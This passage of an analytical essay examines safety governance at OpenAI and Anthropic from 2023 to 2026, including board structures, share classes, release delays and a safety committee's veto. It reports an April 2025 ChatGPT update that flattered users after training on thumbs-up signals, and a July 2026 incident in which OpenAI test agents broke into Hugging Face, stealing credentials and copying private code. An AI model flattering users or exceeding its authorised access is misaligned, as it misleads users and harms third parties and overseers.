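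The team apparently never got the promised computing power. Citing unnamed sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for more. The sources connected Mira Murati and Bob McGrew, who helped run research, with those decisions. OpenAI did not immediately answer questions from Quartz about the report. According to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%.

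How far OpenAI fell short depends on whether it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 or a fifth of all the computing power it used. Suppose it had secured 100 units by that date and used 200 in the following year. The first promise, spread evenly over four years, would come to 5 units a year, while the second would come to 40 for that year. If a team received 2% of the 200 units, it got 4, which is most of the smaller amount but a tenth of the larger. OpenAI's wording supports the smaller reading, but many people understood the larger one.

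Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under its current leaders, but Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do".

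OpenAI then disbanded the Superalignment team. It said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm, according to Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Safety researchers may well have more influence on a model when they sit beside the people building it. But without the team, there was no separate budget to compare with the 20%. By August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Two years later Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that about 200 people worked on safety and that other teams had taken over some of Superalignment's research (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

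Sutskever, a founder with strong and well-documented beliefs about safety, could not get the chips. He had lost his board seat in November 2023 and had no authority over how OpenAI divided its computers. Altman's beliefs are harder to connect with the shortfall. According to Tech Brew, he said in a New Yorker interview that he felt out of step with much traditional thinking about AI safety, but that was two years later. Chips were scarce at OpenAI, and product teams wanted them too. If Kahn's sources are right about Murati, an executive could distrust Altman and still not put safety research first.

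### Two releases of GPT-4o

The day before the resignations, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a faster model that could also listen and speak. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that the team had completed the work but that this was not the best way to do it.

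In August 2024 OpenAI published its results, rating GPT-4o a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other areas it tracked. Its safety policy allowed the release of a medium-risk model, so a longer test might have ended in the same launch. Still, testers who start work after the invitations have gone out are like Aghion and Tirole's thesis examiner, who sees the thesis only when it is finished. Google's annual developer conference opened the day after the launch, so competition explains the hurry at least as well as the leaders' beliefs about AI do.

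In April 2025 the dispute was over an update to the same model, and this time most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI released the update on 25 April, and users soon found that ChatGPT flattered them, praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that it had started to train the model partly on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People tend to like agreement, and the new signal weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. Before the release, automated tests looked good and a trial group of users preferred the update, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had to weigh their impression against the favourable results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, without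 naming the person who had made it, and promised to block launches over such problems in future, even when the measurements looked good.

The thresholds and senior panel in the Preparedness Framework would not have helped much, because the policy covers only severe harms. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from it ten days before the update, but tests of political persuasion would probably have missed flattery anyway. Someone with the authority to stop a release for reasons outside the policy might have helped.

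### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI had capped its investors' returns since 2019, and by 2024 it wanted to remove the cap to attract much more money. It first proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and OpenAI changed its plan in 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

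Jennings and Bonta both supervise charities, which gave them power over OpenAI that its investors and donors lacked. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, and OpenAI's charter names all of humanity. The two officials could set conditions before the restructuring took effect, while Musk had to sue over the original purpose and lost because he had waited too long.

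OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it. At the end of that year, the Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation's percentage may have fallen in March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares for the whole sum, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% (26% × (852 − 122)/852), as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated.

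This dilution does not affect who controls the company, because control depends on special voting stock called Class N. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the Foundation alone appoints the commercial company's directors, and can remove them, as long as it holds Class N stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create other shares that vote on directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. It could also give up its Class N stock, but only the Foundation's directors can decide to do so.

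On safety and security issues, the agreement's strictest clause requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance against other interests.

That rule may restrain them less than it appears to. A director who sincerely believes that early release benefits humanity can still vote for it. The Foundation also has a financial interest. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, a 26% stake would lose $2.6 billion that could otherwise pay for medical research and other charity. A director could reasonably argue that this loss also harms the mission, which would bring profit back into the decision.

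### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it made the committee an independent oversight body without him. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The Decoder listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo (who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023), the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

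Under the agreement with California, the committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models". It can do this even when a model meets the company's own thresholds. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, had scored below OpenAI's warning threshold in the biology tests, the staff panel had found no serious risk, and Altman had approved the launch. The committee could still stop Heron because the testers had only a week, or because they thought it flattered people.

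The agreement also refers to "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions, which the company and the Foundation were to set out in a separate contract. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval, a launch has to wait until the committee agrees, and managers cannot present the committee with a finished release. But if the committee can only object, it must first find out about the launch. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

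Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On other occasions, he said, its requests for more data had also held up a release. He reported no resistance from the company. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

OpenAI has explained its later delays without crediting the committee.

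| Delay | Who acted, according to OpenAI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed models, before mid-May 2026 | The committee | Unpublished |
| Astra, August 2026 | The company, under its safety policy | It could not rule out critical ability in cyberattacks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The company, after researchers raised concerns | It "didn't quite meet the bar" |

The details on Astra come from Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and those on GPT-6.1 from Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the September decision by saying that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

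The committee may have worked on all of these cases privately, or it may have had little to do because the managers were already being careful. Its two formal requests are evidence that its power exists in practice. But a veto matters most when management badly wants to go ahead, and Kolter described no case of that kind. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee would have won such a dispute.

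### Nine people on both boards

After Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, the Foundation had eleven directors. Nine of them, including Altman, also sat on the commercial company's board; Kolter and Christiano did not.

If the commercial board approves a risky launch, the Foundation can overrule it only if some of the same people change their minds. A simple majority of the eleven is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine. Kolter's committee has the same problem. If it still has the four members named in 2024 and decides by majority, he would need two of the other three, who all sit on both boards.

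Some overlap between the boards is useful. Helen Toner and her fellow directors struggled in 2023 partly because they learned so little about the business, and someone who attends the commercial board's meetings will know more. The agreement tries to provide this knowledge without dividing anyone's loyalty. Kolter may attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano is also a non-voting observer there. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer's main weakness is ignorance, so the right to listen could be more useful to Kolter and Christiano than another vote, but only when managers tell the board what they are planning.

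Christiano has better credentials as a sceptic than most company directors. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has written for years about how AI could escape human control. His appointment also met California's requirement that a second director serve only the Foundation within a year of the restructuring. The clause's literal wording, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", suggests that an existing director would leave the commercial board. OpenAI added a newcomer instead, so nobody had to step down. Critics accept that this satisfied the agreement.

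Several directors also have business interests tied to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors who served before Christiano arrived as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that buys OpenAI's products. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, reports that D'Angelo, Altman and Greg Brockman own shares in Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Directors with such interests can lose money elsewhere when OpenAI slows down, though none of this proves that anyone voted for personal gain.

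### Critics' scores and the case for the settlement

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain went through twenty of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general and gave each a verdict.

| Verdict | Number of commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Kolter can observe the commercial board |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
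| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest rules |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety |
| Too early to judge | 2 | A public report on progress |

The eight is probably the most informative number, since the group presumed compliance where it had no sign of a breach and little public information. Its three doubts concern the commitments that matter most for effective control: the mission rule, whether enough directors are independent, and whether the Foundation has the staff for oversight. The group found no public evidence of employees assigned to help the committee, whose members all work part-time. Taylor, the chair of both boards, testified that the Foundation was "a grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company "ensures safety". If he meant this literally, he overlooked the Foundation's other job, which is to oversee the company.

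*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, concluding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but defeated their purpose. It also objects that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, from Superalignment to the Preparedness team, and has removed safety from its mission statement, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). The objection about the mission statement seems weaker than the one about the teams. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thought the missing word "not that consequential" because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to look after safety.

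Defenders of the settlement compare it with OpenAI's first proposal. Jennings said it "requires primacy for safety and security", and her office will get advance notice of significant changes in governance. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it offers stronger protection than the earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. But she doubted that directors who sit on both boards could resist being "dazzled by the potential for profits". Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes another expert who expected a "pretty active role" for the committee but wanted to know how much the boards would overlap.

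Much of this disagreement is about which earlier plan or structure to use for comparison. The nonprofit gained a great deal relative to the first proposal, but relative to the 2019 structure it gave up the profit cap in exchange for a very large endowment and some clearer powers over safety. Both sides agree that how effective those powers are will depend on the people on the boards.

Fried worries instead that directors whom investors cannot remove may one day do something drastic and have it backfire, as the dismissal of Altman did. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the Foundation's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He also cites the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors refused in 2021 to renew an Israeli licence. Its parent company, Unilever,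 lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months and then gave the licensee permanent rights. On this view, the overlap of the boards makes OpenAI more stable for now because it makes a revolt unlikely. Fried also suspects that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it hindered a share sale.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". About 700 agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and the public.

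Altman does not appear in the published account of the decisions that came before it. On 27 June, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity with the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The people handling the problem seem to have treated it as routine, much as OpenAI's executives had misjudged ChatGPT. The published account doesn't show that staff consulted the leadership group or the committee. Even when a few people make a company's release decisions, a dangerous choice can still fall to whoever is on duty.

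The leaders were clearly involved afterwards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and introduced controls that add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but admitted that the incident had made them more urgent. In July, experts told Nolan (2026), writing for Fortune, that the agents might already have crossed a limit at which OpenAI's policy required it to stop. OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

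California opened its own investigation in September. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, it could show who knew about the warnings in June and whether the warnings reached a director. It could also show the committee's role, since California had insisted on the committee's powers.

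### Altman puts off the share sale

On 11 September 2026 Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to do so "given everything happening with safety". He said the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and that he was happy to wait. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported the delay together with appeals for caution from Altman and Dario Amodei.

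The 2027 date was not new. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) traced at least three explanations for it. In June, the reported reason was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner, depending on when it was ready. Altman gave safety as the reason only in September, when the break-in had already made it a difficult time to approach investors.

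Stan adds that this does not rule out the safety explanation. Altman may have had several reasons, and his concern in September may have been sincere. But the company had already chosen the date for other reasons, so his beliefs about safety can at most have made him more willing to keep to it. He also did not fully control the decision, since OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval for some of the changes that a listing might involve.

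Postponing a share sale can spare managers some pressure from the stock market, but it improves safety only if they use the time to repair their safeguards. It also lets OpenAI keep its risks out of public view for longer. Anthropic had to tell investors in its prospectus that it had met its own threshold for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has filed its first papers confidentially, so the public has not yet seen what it would have to disclose.

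## 2023 to 2026: how control of Anthropic is divided

Since Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026, a trust has had the right to elect four of its seven directors, and the founders have had enough votes to choose the other three. At OpenAI, by contrast, one nonprofit appoints every director of the commercial company.

### The trust as designed in 2023

Directors normally depend on shareholders for their seats, so they have little reason to put the public first when doing so is expensive. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public benefit when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company. It therefore let people with no financial stake in Anthropic choose some of the directors.

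The trust has places for five trustees, and Anthropic wanted them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When it closed a funding round in 2023, the company created Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which lets the trust elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), written by lawyers who had worked on the arrangement, notes that the stock had very little financial value. According to Anthropic, the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders but do not manage the business.

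Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. A majority of the existing trustees appoints new ones. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic, like SpaceX, is exempt from the usual requirement for independent directors on the committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of the board seats. The trust's power therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance. The notice rule does not let her veto a candidate, but it gives her time to argue against one.

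The lawyers also described a safeguard for shareholders, a large enough majority of whom could change the trust. The majority required would grow over time, as Anthropic gained experience with the arrangement and had more need to bind itself because its technology was becoming more powerful. The lawyers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

### A majority with an empty seat

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would elect a few directors at first and a majority by 2027. It gained the right to fill four of the seven board seats in February 2026, but had trouble keeping all four filled.

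loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as of 7 October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the trust's four directors sat together for a few weeks at most.

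The vacancy left six directors, three from the trust and three from shareholders. The shareholder directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred shares had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. So for more than four months Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have settled any ordinary question on which the board split evenly, even though the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the directors. The trustees could have ended this by filling the vacancy.

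The trust also had a vacancy. Lichtenberg lists four trustees in October: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had just joined. If the trustees elect directors by majority vote, as they elect new trustees, three of them can choose more than half of Anthropic's board.

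### Five classes of shares

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the founders collective control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The seven founders had split their stake almost equally. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that, without supervoting shares, they would have had only a limited say after the IPO. The structure that followed has five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) calls "novel".

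| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Business partners and Anthropic's charitable fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | No | 50.1% of general votes |
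| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |

In general votes, shareholders vote as a single group, including to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Preferred shareholders picked one of those three before the listing, but the founders can now pick all of them, so outside investors have lost their only seat.

Anthropic's Class N stock has no general votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N, which controls the board. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, all in Class N, according to Zinner. In October, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which probably measures ownership differently. Together, the two companies own more than a quarter of Anthropic and have no say in who sits on its board. Their shares generally become Class A if they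 sell them to an unconnected buyer.

The founders hold Class F through a company called the Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member and so evidently has no vote on the special share, although Anthropic told a reporter that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

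Special voting shares have become common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all newly listed companies. The average over the previous 45 years was about 10%, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Anthropic differs from most such companies because it fixes the founders' percentage of the vote instead of giving each of their shares extra votes, and because a separate body elects most of the directors.

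### Counting the founders' votes

The number of votes that the Class F share carries depends on the number of Class A shares. If there are A Class A shares, Class F must have F votes such that

F/(F + A) = 0.501, which gives F = (0.501/0.499)·A ≈ 1.004·A.

With 12 billion Class A shares, the one Class F share has about 12.05 billion votes, or 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic then issues a billion new Class A shares to buy another company, Class F gains just over a billion votes and keeps its 50.1%. By contrast, Elon Musk's ten-vote shares at SpaceX carry a slightly smaller percentage of the vote each time the company issues new stock.

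The founders also have Class A shares, about 240 million each or 1.68 billion in all. To find out what those add, one needs the size of the company. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion and the offer price of $83, Anthropic has about 18 billion shares. Amazon, Google, the charitable fund and the other partners who bought at the listing hold roughly 6 billion of them in Class N. That leaves about 12 billion in Class A, of which the founders have 14%. Their total is therefore

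50.1% + 14% × 49.9% ≈ 57%,

with about 9% of the company's value. The estimate is rough, because other partners may hold Class N shares as well, which would raise the founders' percentage slightly. Mark Zuckerberg has a similar majority at Meta, but he has it alone.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If all seven did so and the recipients voted independently, the founders would have only 2.8% of Class A votes but still have a majority, 51.5%, of all general votes. Some gifts may not reduce the founders' votes, since Rijo found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

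### From four founders to two

Under the rule in the October filing, a majority of the continuing founders decides how the Class F share votes, so no founder can direct it alone (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A majority takes four people while six or seven founders remain, three while four or five remain, and two when only three are left. The share has 50.1% of the votes throughout, so two founders who together own less than 3% of the company could eventually control a majority of the votes.

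For now, four founders and three trustees could together choose the entire board. The Amodeis would need only two of the other five founders to reach four.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, six remaining founders might divide three against three in an election for one director. Their own Class A shares would cancel out, because each founder owns about the same number. If the other Class A holders preferred one candidate by 70% to 30%, that candidate would receive most of the Class F votes and win. A deadlock among the founders therefore lets public investors decide, which gives the three founders whom those investors support a reason to refuse a compromise.

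If all seven founders vote yes or no, they cannot deadlock. They could do so only if someone abstained or there were more than two candidates.

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. The Class A holders then elect the three directors. The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Companies once used this arrangement to fend off hostile takeovers, since a buyer must win elections in at least two years to replace most of the board. At Anthropic, the trust would still choose a majority of the directors.

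### Who can change or end the trust

The trust is hard to remove through the company's charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an earlier version, concluded that Class T stock lasts until the trust agrees to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot take away the holder's powers before then. It said this result "seems crazy", given what Anthropic had told people about shareholders' power. In October 2026, loops read a newer charter the same way. Converting the stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders.

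So any power to overrule the trustees had to come from the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. The trust also seemed to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which loops thought might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, likewise described the trust as able to block important decisions under rules that outsiders could not read.

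For most of the trust's history, investors could end it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that this took a supermajority of them. The October filing seems to have changed who holds power over the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. The Class E stock would explain the employees' role, since it carries votes only on specified protections and the founders get none of it.

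The founders' new votes affect any rule of this kind. If ending the trust took 75% of general votes, investors might have assembled that majority over the founders' objections before the listing. Now everyone else's Class A shares carry only 43% of the votes, so investors could not reach 75% without the founders. The founders, with 57%, would need about 42% of the remaining votes. If the rule also required a separate vote of employees, investors would have even less influence. A provision that began as protection for Anthropic's investors now, on Mowshowitz's reading, gives power to the people who run the company and work there.

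### The trust against the founders

If a majority of three trustees decided that Dario Amodei should no longer be chief executive, they could not dismiss him themselves. According to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace those who disagreed. Those directors could then remove him by a vote of four to three. The founders could not use their 57% to stop this, since shareholders have no vote on the matter.

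However, the trust would need all four of its directors to win a vote on Amodei's job. If one of their seats were empty, the vote would be tied three to three. The rule on conflicts of interest would probably prevent Amodei from breaking the tie, but the motion would still lack a majority. According to Zinner's chart of the final structure, one of the trust's four seats also needs an additional approval. If the founders have any influence over that approval, the trustees may be able to rely on only three directors.

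After a successful vote, the founders could turn to the employees. The employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and would also have formal votes on some questions. Many joined because they cared about safety, and the trustees might win over a good number of them by explaining themselves better than OpenAI's directors did. But most were recent recruits who had heard regularly from Dario Amodei.

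The founders are not a single bloc either. Four of them would have to agree to use the Class F share against the trust, so a chief executive who had lost his co-founders' confidence would be at real risk of losing his job. The trust could probably win the first vote, but the founders could probably win the second if they stayed united.

### Investors against both

If Anthropic held back a profitable model for six months, its share price fell by a third, and every outside investor wanted the model on sale, the investors still could not elect a director or pass a resolution against the founders' wishes. Their Class A shares have 43% of the general votes. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

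Amazon could try to gain votes by selling its 14.6% stake, about 2.6 billion shares, which would become Class A if unconnected buyers bought them. The founders' part of Class A would then fall from 14% to about 11.5%. But Class F would expand to match the new votes, so the founders' share of all votes would fall only from 57% to about 56%.

Investors would have more influence through their contracts than through shareholder votes. Several of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, and their contracts govern when it can draw on their financing. After the listing, Google still had a conditional commitment to provide up to $10 billion. Rijo found that Google could tie funding to revenue targets, which a long pause might cause Anthropic to miss. A supplier with no vote could then make the pause more expensive simply by applying the contract. Zinner cautions that the existence of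 these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

A falling share price also puts pressure on people inside the company. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, and many employees are partly paid in stock. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the governance structure. The trustees are the best protected from this pressure because they have no stake. The founders' votes are protected, but they and their staff could still lose money.

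### A dangerous release that the chief executive wants

A launch is the hardest case for the structure. Dario Amodei might want to release a model, with the agreement of the other officer whose approval Anthropic's safety policy requires, while two researchers think the tests missed something serious. Shareholders don't vote on releases, so Class A and Class F shares have no bearing on the decision. The trustees cannot forbid the release either. The charter of October 2026 required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain transactions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Selling customers access to a model differs from transferring it, and loops does not mention such sales among the examples.

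Somebody would have to tell a director about the tests. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both from the trust's side. If they heard about the tests on Tuesday, they could ask for an urgent board meeting and try to persuade a majority to vote for a delay.

If the three directors whom the founders elect vote for the launch, all four of the trust's directors must vote against it to stop it. If each is 80% likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If one of the other three directors is instead equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a majority for delay rises to about 61%. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why the loss of an investor's seat matters. That director was not beholden to the founders, even if investors do not usually ask for delay.

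The trustees could replace a director who voted for the launch, but they are unlikely to do so in time to stop it. Their power is better suited to dealing with a chief executive who repeatedly takes risks than with a single rushed decision. The trust could also influence the vote without acting, if directors oppose a reckless launch because they expect to lose their seats over it. That depends on the directors learning of the danger before the model is released.

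### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the best-known case against the arrangement before any of these documents were public. It argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, that Anthropic had not published the details, and that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

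Some of this has proved wrong. The trust got its majority of seats early, and the charter turned out to protect the trust's stock rather well. The main point has held up better. The trustees have elected directors nobody objected to, which does not show that they could insist on one the founders opposed. They also left a seat empty for months while the chief executive could break ties, which does not suggest that they wanted a confrontation.

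Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who worries about OpenAI's irremovable directors, sees the same weakness as a merit. According to Fortune, he argues that Anthropic is the better model of the two because its investors could terminate the trust. Fried and the essay largely agree on the facts but disagree about which mistake is worse, a trust that blocks a sound decision or investors who remove a trust for blocking a bad one. Anyone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe will fear the second more, since a company can recover from the revenue it loses when a sound decision is blocked.

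Fried's argument also concerned the company before its listing. If the founders and employees now hold the switch, it protects the founders from the trustees and no longer protects investors from them in the way he had in mind.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely through Class F, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. He considers the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his view. The four have useful experience in global health, national security, central banking and physics, but none made a career in AI safety, the first field on Anthropic's list in 2023. Shah has spoken of the need for trustees who understand competition between nations. These trustees could recognise a dishonest executive or a reckless foreign deal as well as anyone, but they would need expert advice to judge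 a disputed test of a model's abilities, and most of the experts work for the company.

The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing as an experiment in corporate governance on the podcast episode *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). The trust's lawyers had used the word "experiment" three years earlier, when Anthropic was a small private company. Frazier's earlier question, whether anyone must defer to the board over a dangerous release, is more practical than how votes are divided, because even a carefully chosen board can do little about decisions that never reach it.

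In its filing, Anthropic defended this arrangement by describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A group of seven is also less dangerous than a single controller, because four of them have to agree. Investors who want faster returns cannot remove them, and if they go wrong, the trust, which has no stake in the company, can still change the majority of the board. This protects reasonably well against pressure from the stock market, but less well against the founders being wrong about a risk, since they chose one another, share much of the same outlook, and may be able to overrule the trust with the help of employees they hired.

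Anthropic also planned for a future without the trust. The Class T stock has no expiry date, but the company wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission ever acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though only shareholders could enforce them.

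## 2026: what Anthropic's leaders did when safety had a cost

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they did not trust its leaders with a dangerous technology, and then built the same technology. They justify this with a theory about competition that Dario Amodei calls the "race to the top". In 2026 they had to decide how much to give up for safety when they might lose a government customer, sales or their lead over rivals.

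### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He concludes that a careful company can make its rivals' models safer as well as its own by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible". Rivals can copy its published safety methods, and its reputation attracts researchers they also want to hire. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

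For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

A company that is far behind has little of this influence. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. But he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

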